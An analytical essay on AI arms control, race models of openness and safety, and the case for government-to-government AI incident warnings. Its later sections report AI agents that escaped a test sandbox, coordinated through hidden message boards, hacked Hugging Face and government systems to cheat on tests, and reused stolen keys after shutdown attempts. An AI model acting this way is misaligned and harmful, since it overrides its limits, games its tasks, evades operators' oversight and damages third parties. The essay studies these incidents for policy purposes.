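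Both of Fearon's explanations appear in this result. Inspections could remove the private information, but the monitor can't credibly promise not to exploit what its inspectors see.

In practice, the severity of the trade-off depends largely on which other secrets are kept near what is being inspected. A data centre that trains a frontier model may also serve commercial customers and the armed forces, so an inspector who came to check one training run could also learn about the commercial and military work. In the two-sided version of the model, where both states can arm and each can monitor the other, a trade-off that is too severe for either state prevents a deal.

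### Iraq's palaces and Britain's empty stores

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed international inspectors, almost always at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the premises of his Special Security Office. The palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but Saddam also lived in them. The security office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and guarding Saddam. A thorough search for weapons would also have shown how to kill or overthrow him.

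Saddam had good reason to worry about this. The United States was helping his domestic opponents at the time, and Coe and Vaynman write that the CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. On captured recordings, Iraqi officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons. They assumed that an innocent government would seldom refuse, which is the mistake in the table's fourth row. Some intelligence analysts suggested that Saddam might also be protecting himself. But by 2002 the agencies' conclusion that Iraq was still pursuing such weapons rested almost entirely on presumption. Since Iraq was known to be good at concealment, finding nothing did little to reassure the agencies.

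They had reason to be suspicious. Iraq had hidden most of its biological weapons programme for years after the 1991 Gulf War, and inspectors learned of it only because Saddam's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. Many accounts instead explain Iraq's obstruction as a bluff to deter Iran, but Coe and Vaynman reject this, citing the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, who found no evidence for it.

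Coe and Vaynman go further and argue that without the trade-off there would have been no war in 2003. This is harder to accept because it depends on Washington settling for disarmament and leaving Saddam in power after years of trying to remove him.

The great powers had faced the same problem between the world wars. The Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited the size, total tonnage and guns of large warships, and held back naval competition until the mid-1930s. They did not provide for inspections, which were unnecessary because battleships took years to build, usually in the open. Spies and newspapers could report any serious violation long before the ship was ready.

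Talks on limiting aircraft and armies failed. Outsiders could not check such limits from a distance, because a factory that made airliners could soon switch to bombers and a country with conscription could expand its army quickly. The governments knew that inspectors could check them, because the Allies had closely supervised Germany's disarmament after the First World War and thought the supervision had worked.

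Britain refused inspections for itself, partly because it was weaker than it looked. The Admiralty wrote in 1932 that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. Inspectors would have shown France what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", and France would then have doubted Britain's promise to help defend it against Germany. The United States similarly worried about letting Japan see the state of its defences in the Philippines. A government that has fallen behind in AI could refuse inspectors for the same reason, and its rival could easily mistake the refusal for a sign of hidden strength.

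Coe and Vaynman suggest ways to ease the trade-off. A third party could inspect a state and report only whether it was complying, but both sides would have to trust the third party, and the CIA's use of the inspections in Iraq shows why they might not. A technical check that gave only a yes or a no would serve the same purpose. Negotiators can also restrict what inspectors see, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the 1987 INF Treaty, which banned their intermediate-range missiles.

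### Why AI is harder to check than a battleship

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) identify two properties of a technology that determine how severe its trade-off is. The first is how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian uses. If the two look alike, the monitor needs to see more to be confident. The second is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. The more widely they use it, the more an inspector will learn about other things. In the model, uses that are hard to distinguish raise the minimum level of monitoring, and wider use makes the slope steeper.

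Vaynman and Volpe compared 24 technologies on both properties and found a clear pattern.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian versions easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles from about 1970: limits, with a wide choice of ways to check them | Warships and aircraft: limits in many cases, checked by each side's own intelligence or by restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Production of nuclear material: intrusive inspections to check that its use is peaceful | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970: almost no agreements |

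They call the bottom-right combination a "dead zone" for arms control. The only agreement they found there, the Biological Weapons Convention, had major verification problems.

Satellites are an example of a technology that ended up in the dead zone. Early satellites had few uses, and American intelligence was confident that it could tell a scientific satellite from an orbiting bomb. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 could therefore ban strategic weapons in orbit without providing for verification. By the 1970s, armed forces and businesses were coming to depend on satellites, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it.

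The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons. Soviet negotiators wanted any ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that the shuttle was not a weapon, but they struggled to find a way for the Soviets to verify this. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it couldn't verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections that might help could reveal too much about American satellites.

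Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone too. A military AI system may look no different from a civilian one unless an inspector can examine its inner workings, and few states would allow that because so many of their other systems will rely on AI. Events since 2023 have mostly supported them. The American armed forces, for instance, were ordered to adopt the same frontier models that companies sell to the public. Still, their claim that the obstacles to controlling AI are insurmountable is a forecast from few cases, since only five of the technologies they studied fell into the dead zone. Political relations also affected the outcomes. The anti-satellite talks, for example, took place during some of the worst years of the late Cold War.

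Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept that states are unlikely to succeed in controlling AI in general, but are more hopeful about controlling a project to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all mental tasks. Such a project would need enormous data centres that other countries could see being built, and nothing else in the economy would depend on it until it succeeded. States could also keep its training computers away from those that run military AI, so that inspectors would learn less about the military systems. Katzke and Futerman add that a race to superintelligence would be so dangerous for everyone that states should accept some exposure to prevent one, and could make do with imperfect monitoring.

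They concede that control would become harder if developers spread training across many sites or found much more efficient methods. They should give the second condition more weight, because better algorithms have quickly reduced the computing that models need. A superintelligence project also probably wouldn't be separate from civilian AI. The companies most likely to attempt one already train general-purpose models and sell access to them, so an inspector would have to distinguish the project from ordinary business.

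Vaynman and Volpe propose that states limit what others do with such technologies rather than what they possess. An agreement not to attack hospitals with AI, for instance, would not require anyone to inspect a model, because the victim would notice the attack. They acknowledge that states can respond to a violation only after it has done harm.

### A warning has no compliance to check

The comparison with arms control doesn't hold when one government is only warning another. A state that promises not to build something must keep the promise for years, and its rival needs a way to detect cheating. A warning involves no such promise, so the transparency requirement doesn't apply. If a government reports that an agent running from certain addresses has entered a power company's network, the company's engineers can check their own records without seeing the model, visiting the data centre or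 trusting the sender's motives.

The security requirement still applies, because even a short message reveals some information. But the sender chooses what to include in a message, whereas an inspector may notice things that nobody meant to show.

Rivals can also misuse warnings. A hostile government could invent an intrusion to make the other side shut down equipment, or to watch how it responds. It could also present a failed attack as an accident. Engineers can confirm that an AI agent is in the network, but not why it is there, so a government's claim that nobody ordered the intrusion remains as hard to believe as any other denial.

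A denial can be more believable if it includes details that help the victim find the agent. A government that had lost control of the agent would have good reason to share them, but one that wanted it to stay in the power company's network would be unlikely to. A message that promptly provides usable addresses should therefore reduce suspicion, though by less if the victim has already found the agent and the sender knows it.

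## Does knowing more about a rival make an AI race safer?

In a race to build a powerful technology, knowing more about a rival can increase the danger, because a team that learns its rival is close behind has a new reason to skip safety tests. Knowing more probably does make rivals safer when two governments are trying to understand a single break-in, since secrecy may make them suspicious of each other.

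### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) studies this problem with a simple mathematical model in which several teams race to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, µ. It then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

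A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't care who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1. The maximum capability, µ, determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is large, skipping precautions seldom changes who wins.

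Suppose two bitter rivals, with e = 1 and µ = 2, have capabilities of 1.2 and 1.0. If both figures are public, the weaker team can overtake by dropping its precautions, unless the leader drops most of its own. The weaker team has nothing to lose, because it thinks defeat is as bad as disaster. The leader therefore keeps a safety level of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If each team knew only its own capability, each would set its safety level at half its capability. The leader would still win, with a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster would be 40 per cent.

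Knowledge instead makes the race safer when the teams are far apart, say with capabilities of 1.8 and 0.4. A leader that knows the gap takes every precaution, since the weaker team couldn't catch up even if it took none. Without that knowledge, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.9 in case the rival is close behind, which leaves a 10 per cent chance of disaster.

When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. To see why, suppose the leader chooses safety s. If the weaker team lets the leader win, its payoff is (1 − e)s. To win instead, it must cut its own safety to just below s minus the lead, which becomes its payoff. Taking that risk gives it a higher payoff only if the lead is smaller than e times s.

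Averaging over every possible pair of capabilities gives these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Maximum capability (µ) | Enmity (e) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

For the bitter rivals in the example, public knowledge raises the risk from 33 to 42 per cent. Complete ignorance is safest, because a team that doesn't know its own strength gains little by taking risks. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when nobody knew how hard advanced AI would be to build or which route would lead to it. Companies that constantly test their models can hardly remain that ignorant.

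Public knowledge lowers the risk from 56 to 42 per cent when µ is 1 and enmity is 0.5. With those values, a visible lead of 0.5 is enough for the leader to take every precaution, whereas a team that knows only its own capability never chooses a safety level above two-thirds. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggested encouraging teams to share what they know when skill matters little and enmity is low, and to keep it private otherwise. They added that secrecy can get in the way of the trust teams need to reach an agreement.

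### How much luck decides the race

In that model the higher score always wins. Real research depends partly on luck, so Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced the rule with a probability. If one state's score is ahead by d, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−m × d))

where exp is the exponential function and m measures how decisive the race is. A state that is ahead by 0.2 wins 60 per cent of the time if m is 2, 77 per cent if m is 6 and 98 per cent if m is 20. As m grows without limit, luck disappears and the model becomes the one that Armstrong and colleagues built.

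Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive. In their main simulation, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is safer until decisiveness (m) reaches about 6. In a highly decisive race, two states that can see they are nearly even cut safety because a tiny advantage would win. When luck makes that advantage less reliable, both quickly become more careful. A weak state that can't see its rival has less reason to change, so it keeps taking risks.

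In the basic model, the risk depends only on how careless the winner is. Emery-Xu and colleagues also tried a version in which the loser runs dangerous tests too. Each state then cuts safety further, because its own precautions protect it from only part of the danger. This version is closer to AI, where any developer's system can cause an accident whether or not that developer is ahead.

People disagree about how decisive an AI race would be. The value of m would be high if a lead of a few months let one country's systems improve themselves beyond anyone's reach, and low if a rival could soon catch up through distillation or its own research. States act on their beliefs about this. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important findings on fission. By 1942, the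 American and British governments were much more confident that they could build a bomb soon. American spending rose sharply, and the project went ahead with its first test despite the physicist Edward Teller's fear that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that exaggerated claims of rapid progress can by themselves raise the risk. Their example was the excitement over language models, which looks much less excessive now, but that doesn't affect their argument.

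### Do rivals behave like this?

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with several Cold War cases. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build its own missiles. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a credible account of Soviet capabilities might have prevented the race, but the later figures make this doubtful. American officials learned in 1961 that their estimates had been wrong, yet the United States had more than 1,000 of these missiles by 1965. Fear of being behind may have started the build-up, but the United States continued it for some other reason.

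Sputnik fits the model better. The Soviet Union publicly launched the first satellite in October 1957, and the United States, which had been close behind but not hurrying, sped up its own programme and launched one four months later. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990 and no rival joined a race, but it had no close competitor, so its case is weak evidence of how secrecy affects two leading powers.

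More recent work casts doubt on the hope that a state will give up once it learns it is far behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose unsafe development more often when they were behind, and they also responded to their opponent's choice in the previous round. Players in an experiment aren't governments, but the result suggests that learning of a rival's lead can make a state reckless. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an earlier model of states racing to use risky technologies, the state that is behind holds back until it catches up, provided that the rivalry is moderate or the state isn't very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite work by Stafford and others in which a wider gap lowers the risk between moderate rivals and raises it between bitter ones.

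When a race goes on for years, each side can also use information about its rival to respond to what the rival does. The models by Armstrong and colleagues and Emery-Xu and colleagues don't allow this, because each side chooses its safety level only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that continually choose how fast to advance while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. If either firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When the danger is low, the firms may race, and they cannot keep to a safe pace permanently.

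Hidden capabilities make such restraint harder to sustain, according to the summary of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by the economists Fudenberg and Koh. This is plausible, because a firm that can't see its rival speeding up can't respond in time, and so has less reason to trust the arrangement. Secrecy that calms a short race could therefore undermine a long-term understanding to go slowly.

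### Openness about capability, safety methods and goals

Much of the disagreement about openness comes from treating it as one thing. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) separately considers the effects of developers publishing their code and science, their safety methods, their systems' capabilities and their goals.

Publishing code and scientific methods worries him most, because it would bring competitors closer together near the end of the race. Suppose an advanced AI needed six more months of work to make it safe after the rest of it was finished. A developer with a year's lead could do that work and stay ahead, but one with a month's lead would have to choose between safety and winning. A developer with a small lead could face the same choice if a safe system ran much more slowly than an unsafe one.

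Bostrom is less sure about openness on capabilities. Such openness would help governments and the public prepare for what is coming, and could lead to more safety work where it is most needed. But he accepts that in some models of an AI race, it makes the race worse. Governments can get most of the benefit by knowing what systems can do and what developers plan, without seeing any code.

He calls openness about safety methods "unambiguously good", provided it doesn't reveal too much else. The race model supports this view. A new method that halves the speed a team must give up for each unit of safety has the same effect as doubling µ. For two bitter rivals who start with µ at 1, the risk falls from 67 per cent to 33 per cent if capabilities are private, or to 42 per cent if they are public. But both teams have to adopt the method, and Bucknall and colleagues warn that a state that believes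 it is ahead may refuse to share.

Outsiders may also help more with safety than with capability. Bostrom argues that developers can more easily fool themselves about how safe their AI is than about how well it works, because poor performance soon becomes obvious.

Openness about goals can reduce enmity. A team that expects to share in the benefits of a rival's success has less reason to cut corners. In the model, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.5 when µ is 2 and capabilities are public lowers the risk from 42 to 23 per cent. But a government can announce generous goals as easily as it can deny an attack. Bostrom suggests more substantial commitments, such as joint research ventures and competitors owning shares in one another. These would suit companies better than hostile governments. *The IAEA Solution* models a possible bargain between states, in which the leader shares some discoveries if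 the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. When the rewards of leading are high, the bargain works only if the gap between the two states is of certain sizes.

Publishing code does less harm while advanced AI is still far off, since the information would probably spread anyway. A developer could be open at first and secretive later. But if everyone knows it can do that, its early openness is no guarantee that it will share the benefits in the end.

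### Showing a capability or hiding it

Governments sometimes reveal a capability to frighten a rival. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) examines when this makes sense for capabilities that depend on secrecy to work. The title refers to the film *Dr Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will retaliate automatically against a nuclear attack but doesn't tell anyone in time, so the machine deters nobody. But a rival that learns about a capability may also learn to defeat it. In the 1960s the United States could secretly track Soviet missile submarines. After a spy ring told Moscow, the Americans needed years to recover even part of this ability.

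Green and Long's advice depends on how easily the owner could replace the capability and how easily the rival could counter it. In the early 1980s, according to East German intelligence, the United States had a programme called CANOPY WING for interfering with Soviet military command systems. Nothing else could do the same job and the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses fairly cheaply, so the programme was worth hiding. In 1983, however, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio messages to show that Moscow was lying about shooting down a Korean airliner. The United States had other ways of listening, and Soviet air defences would have been slow and expensive to change. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long (2019) find the same pattern in long peacetime competitions, where states are more likely to reveal a capability when they could duplicate it and when they doubt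 that the rival can respond.

A state can also show what a technology can do without explaining how it works. In *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long's research, Holmes (2020) gives the example of a navy that shows it can hit ships at a certain distance while hiding the missile's technical details. The United States apparently did something similar with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, while feeding the Soviets false information about the technology. This may have helped deterrence, but a government that mixes lies into its disclosures will find it harder to make a rival believe its warnings.

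Applied to AI, Green and Long's tests suggest that a government should hide a way of breaking into one particular system, since a single repair could defeat it. A general improvement in a model's skill is safer to reveal, because a rival can't simply patch it. Their theory treats a rival's adaptation as a loss for the side that revealed the capability. But if the rival responds by fixing security flaws in its hospitals and power grid, the next AI agent that goes astray will do less damage there, which both governments should want.

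### News of a lead and news of a danger

The race models leave out much of what happens in the power-company case. In the models, a disaster hurts everyone equally, and there are no smaller accidents to learn from. But the power-company break-in happens during the race, harms one country and leaves the other to explain it. The models also assume that neither side could mistake an accident for an attack and that all public information is true. Khrushchev's missiles show that the last assumption is unrealistic.

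The models also treat each competitor as a single decision-maker. A government might want caution while its companies race each other at home and advertise their AI systems' abilities to customers, so it can't always keep a lead private. Most of the models also leave out what causes secrecy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing itself is likely to promote secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder.

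News that a rival is ahead may provoke an attack as well as speed up the race. Katzke and Futerman argue that a state might attack a rival's data centres if it expected AI to give that rival a decisive military advantage.

News of a shared danger, by contrast, can lower the risk. In the example of the two bitter rivals, winning is worth 1, while losing and disaster are both worth 0. If both teams learn that disaster is actually worth −1, losing is then halfway between disaster and victory, which is mathematically the same as an enmity of 0.5. With µ at 2, the risk falls from 33 to 19 per cent if capabilities are private, and from 42 to 23 per cent if they are public. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly models loss of control as a cost to both the developer and its rival, and argues that self-interest could lead countries to halt work on superintelligence.

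News of a danger makes the race safer only if both sides believe it. If only one does, it slows down alone and may lose to a less careful competitor. The side that discovers the danger therefore has a selfish reason to convince its rival.

Some dangers are hard to describe without revealing a lead. If a developer reports that its agent ignored an order to stop, other developers learn about a fault that their own systems may share. If it reports that the agent escaped by finding unknown flaws in well-defended software, they also learn that an AI agent can find such flaws. Anthropic's announcement about Mythos warned defenders everywhere, but it also gave competitors something to aim for. The short warning that would help the power company, however, would reveal little to its government about who is ahead.

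## Why do more capable AI systems make warnings more valuable?

Unlike a program that only answers questions, an AI agent can enter a foreign power company's network without orders and do serious damage before diplomats have met, so an early warning is more valuable. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into organisations that nobody had told them to attack. Similar models also help criminals attack either country. If operators cannot stop a system themselves, they may need the rival's help.

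### Agents that cross borders without orders

The July breach of Hugging Face is the best-documented case. OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which a model tries to break into software and retrieve a hidden answer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability and tried to block their internet access. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents stuck on these tasks left notes for one another in a shared storage service, found a way onto the internet through it, and went looking for the answers. Some guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers. They ran commands on dozens of its servers and copied some private data, but this did not improve their scores.

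Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the episode over six days at OpenAI's offices for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the improvised message board. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI limited the review to the events of 7–13 July, so it does not independently assess what the company missed earlier.

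Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alarm inside OpenAI led its staff to the agents, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them during its own investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that this was how OpenAI found out it was responsible.

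If the victim had been a Chinese government computing centre, its engineers would have seen a coordinated intruder using stolen credentials and previously unknown flaws, with a trail leading to an American company. OpenAI says the agents behaved like the people behind established hacking campaigns. An employee of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was cautiously mapping what it could do. A spy preparing for later sabotage would do the same. Hardly anyone in Beijing would have guessed that the intruder was looking for the answers to a test.

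A warning could not have prevented this break-in, because OpenAI learned of its role a week after the agents had finished attacking Hugging Face. An American denial on 17 July would have been sincere but worthless, because nobody in Washington or at OpenAI knew the facts. A later message could still have changed how Beijing understood the attack. The two companies settled who was responsible by comparing the credentials each had found. A Chinese agency would be very unlikely to send such a list to an American company, but it might let officials compare the credentials through a government channel.

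Testing mistakes can also send agents to strangers' systems. OpenAI describes a test by a partner company, Irregular, in which the models were supposed to attack an imaginary target. The target's name matched a real internet address, and a configuration error had left the test connected to the internet. Nobody had chosen that address as a target, so the same mistake could have led the models to a Chinese hospital or an American county office. In such cases, a prompt notice could tell the victim the dates and purpose of the test, but it could not prove that the test had really been misconfigured.

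After the July breach, OpenAI reviewed the records of a training run that had contributed to the main model involved. As the run went on, agents more often searched for hidden files, inspected network settings, probed the limits of their tools and sent one another unauthorised messages. The training had rewarded some of the cheating, which may have made the model more likely to use similar methods in its cybersecurity tests. Although this was one company's review of one model, it contradicts the assumption that more capable models will automatically follow their instructions. METR has documented dozens of further incidents across all the major AI companies, and Anthropic has reported agents that escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

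The targets have already included American government bodies. In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had accessed data from the Census Bureau and the SEC, the financial regulator, and had tried to hack the Education Department's website (DiMolfetta, 2026, *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*). Washington could question OpenAI directly. Less than three weeks before the news, American security agencies had accused six Chinese companies of distillation, so if the agents had belonged to a Chinese laboratory, few officials would have believed that it was an accident.

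Sometimes the wrong foreign country could come under suspicion. WIRED alleged in October that a contractor from the consultancy Accenture had connected a personal Claude agent to a system on the Pentagon's unclassified network. According to IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* (2026), the agent ran there for about two months and appears to have sent passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. Accenture says an independent investigation found no merit in the allegations. But if something like this did happen and the website was in China, the evidence would look like Chinese espionage, and Beijing would have no information that could clear up the mistake.

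### Thirteen hours for the agents, three months for the people

At Hugging Face, the agents took less than 13 hours to get from a first foothold to administrator-level control of several groups of servers. Human attackers are getting faster too. BolNews' *Canada says hackers using AI tools breached government networks* (2026) reports the insurer QBE's estimate that attackers can now begin exploiting a system within 30 minutes of getting in, down from about 100 minutes in 2021.

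Companies and governments have been far slower. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare health insurance. OpenAI recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of old training and testing runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia's address for public tip-offs, where staff found the message almost 36 hours later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs these steps from documents the government gave to parliament.

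| Stage | Dates | Days | What could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's record of it | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 | Better monitoring by the company |
| From that record to the email | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 | A duty to report, or a stricter company rule |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 | A staffed contact point with a route to senior officials |

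A communication line between two governments would have helped only with the last nine of these 92 days, which it might have cut to a few hours. OpenAI's own delays account for the other 83.

Even a friendly government was angry about the delay. Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to disclose the intrusion, according to *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026). If the portal had belonged to China's health authorities, they might have found the intruder in their own records during the summer and then heard nothing from the United States for three months. Beijing would then have wondered whether the American government had also known since August. Washington would wonder the same about Beijing if a Chinese company's agent had entered the American Medicare system.

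Some events would leave even less time. In *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, Ruhl (2024) imagines an American drone that malfunctions or loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea. The American military would want to tell Chinese commanders that the drone's actions were unintended. In another example, China learns that a third country's most advanced system has begun gathering money on the stock markets and trying to enter systems linked to critical infrastructure. The two governments might have only minutes to act together.

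An agent can move through a network in hours, too fast for messages between officials to stop it, so automatic defences have to contain it. A warning can still prevent a mistaken retaliation if it arrives before officials decide how to respond. They usually need longer than the agent does, because they must gather evidence and agree on a response. In the drone case, however, a local commander might fire before anyone in either capital made a call.

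### Attackers whom neither government controls

OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including open ones, to soon match the abilities its agents showed in July. Criminals are already using AI tools. According to BolNews, a Reuters survey of 16 companies that respond to, study or insure against cyberattacks found widespread increases in attacks in October, with many companies reporting rises of 30 to 100 per cent on the previous year. These increases don't prove that AI caused all the attacks, and some of the companies sell protection, but the governments that were recently attacked blame AI.

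On 25 November Canada's foreign ministry discovered a breach of the system it uses for export permits, including permits for military goods. The breach affected 4,600 people or organisations and 125,000 documents, according to BetaKit's *AI-assisted cyberattack breached Canada’s military export system, government says*. Britain's prime minister said AI tools had enabled an attack on the welfare and pensions department, and the European Commission had been dealing with another such attack since 22 October. When Canada announced its breach, it did not name the attackers or link the breach to the other two cases, according to WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026).

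If the intruder had instead entered the American system for export licences, investigators would have suspected China at once, because the United States had just tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies. Five days after the Canadian discovery, China announced export licences for robots, and a similar breach at its commerce ministry would have made investigators suspect Washington. But a criminal gang that sells documents could have carried out either breach. Identifying the model used in the attack would not reveal the culprit, because anyone can download a Chinese open model and use it against an American hospital, and a gang with the stolen weights of an American model could attack a Chinese bank.

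When attackers use the same tools against two rival governments, each government may hold only half of the evidence. If one tells the other that both are under attack, they are less likely to blame each other. Warnings also help with repairs. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security says attackers use AI to repeat the stages of an attack across many targets, often through well-known weaknesses. An early victim can therefore tell later ones what to fix. The same reasoning applies to AI that helps people build biological weapons, which The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* lists among the concerns shared by the United States and China.

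A warning would not stop the attackers, and its recipient could still doubt who they worked for. Governments sometimes use criminals to do work they want to deny, so the credibility of a warning that blames a gang depends on the evidence sent with it.

### When the operators need help to stop it

OpenAI stopped its agents once it understood what they were doing, but that took 11 days after they reached the internet on 8 July. It had missed earlier chances. On 27 June its staff traced unusual activity to the same test and decided not to stop it. In early July they rebuilt the storage service after the agents' activity caused an outage, which also wiped the message board. The agents had a new board by 8 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signals that the company missed or failed to act on.

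The cleanup also took time. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys left by earlier agents and used them to regain administrator access. By 23 July, OpenAI had shut down all the work it knew to involve the main family of models, but it then found one more version still running and stopped it on 29 July. These events fit the definition of loss of control, though a mild form in which the operators could not stop something they had not noticed. One of the outside investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot that might be the last. That is a personal judgement that nobody can test yet, but if it is right, the first severe case could come without another warning.

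The agents also used other companies' services to reach Hugging Face. They stored material in a customer's account on one service and ran commands from another customer's application on a second service. A developer can't switch off another company's computers. If those services had been in China, OpenAI would have needed Chinese help to remove whatever the agents had left there, and the Chinese owners would have needed to know what to look for.

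Loss of control differs from most embarrassing accidents because the country sending the warning may need its rival to act. A warning would let the rival's engineers disconnect the affected machines, preserve the evidence and search for copies. It could also prompt developers there to check for the same fault. A warning would not restore control if the system had already spread to machines that neither government could find, and the rival might suspect that the warning was a trick.

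### When is a notice worth sending?

A simple calculation can compare what a notice gains with what it gives away:

p × r × L > C

Here p is the chance that the rival will mistake an accident for a deliberate attack if it receives no notice, and r is the fraction by which the notice reduces that chance. L is the sender's loss if the rival makes that mistake, for example through sanctions or retaliation. C is the harm to the sender from what the notice reveals. The notice is worth sending when the left-hand side is larger.

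Suppose the rival has a 10 per cent chance of misreading an agent's entry into the power company. A notice would halve that chance, and a mistake would cost the sender $2 billion. The notice then saves an expected 0.1 × 0.5 × $2 billion = $100 million. If the information it reveals is worth $40 million to the sender, the net gain is $60 million. The table gives this case and three others, all with invented numbers.

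| Event | p | r | L | Expected saving | C | Send it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent enters the power company's network | 10% | 50% | $2,000m | $100m | $40m | Yes |
| Agent copies minor statistics from a public website | 1% | 50% | $200m | $1m | $5m | No |
| Agent enters the power company, and the notice explains a flaw the sender wants to keep | 10% | 50% | $2,000m | $100m | $300m | No |
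| The same event, but the notice leaves out the flaw | 10% | 30% | $2,000m | $60m | $40m | Yes |

In the last row, only the shorter message is worth sending, even though it is less convincing than the full account. A government that considered only the full account would have sent nothing.

The formula leaves out the damage a notice lets the victim avoid. A purely selfish sender would count that damage only if it might also hurt the sender, perhaps through a shared supplier or a demand for compensation. Counting it would strengthen the case for sending a notice, especially when criminals are attacking both countries.

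Suppose that the staff, equipment and exercises for a permanent channel cost $90 million a year. In an incident like the one in the first row, a notice saves $100 million and costs $40 million. The channel therefore loses $30 million in a year with one such incident, gains $30 million with two, and gains $510 million with ten. More frequent incidents can therefore justify building the channel, but they don't change the net value of each notice. Even a hundred incidents like the website case would not justify a single notice, because each notice would cost more than it saved.

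Frequency could matter indirectly by changing the other quantities. If stray agents became so common that p fell from 10 to 3 per cent, the power-company notice would save only $30 million and would no longer be worth its cost. A state could also disguise an attack as one of the accidents, which would make honest notices less convincing and lower r. A record of accurate warnings, however, would raise r. Repeated notices might also raise C by letting a rival piece together facts that no single message reveals.

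Greater capability strengthens the case for each notice. A more skilful intrusion looks more like the work of a state, which raises p, and an agent that can shut down a power grid raises L.

### Secrecy gains value as well

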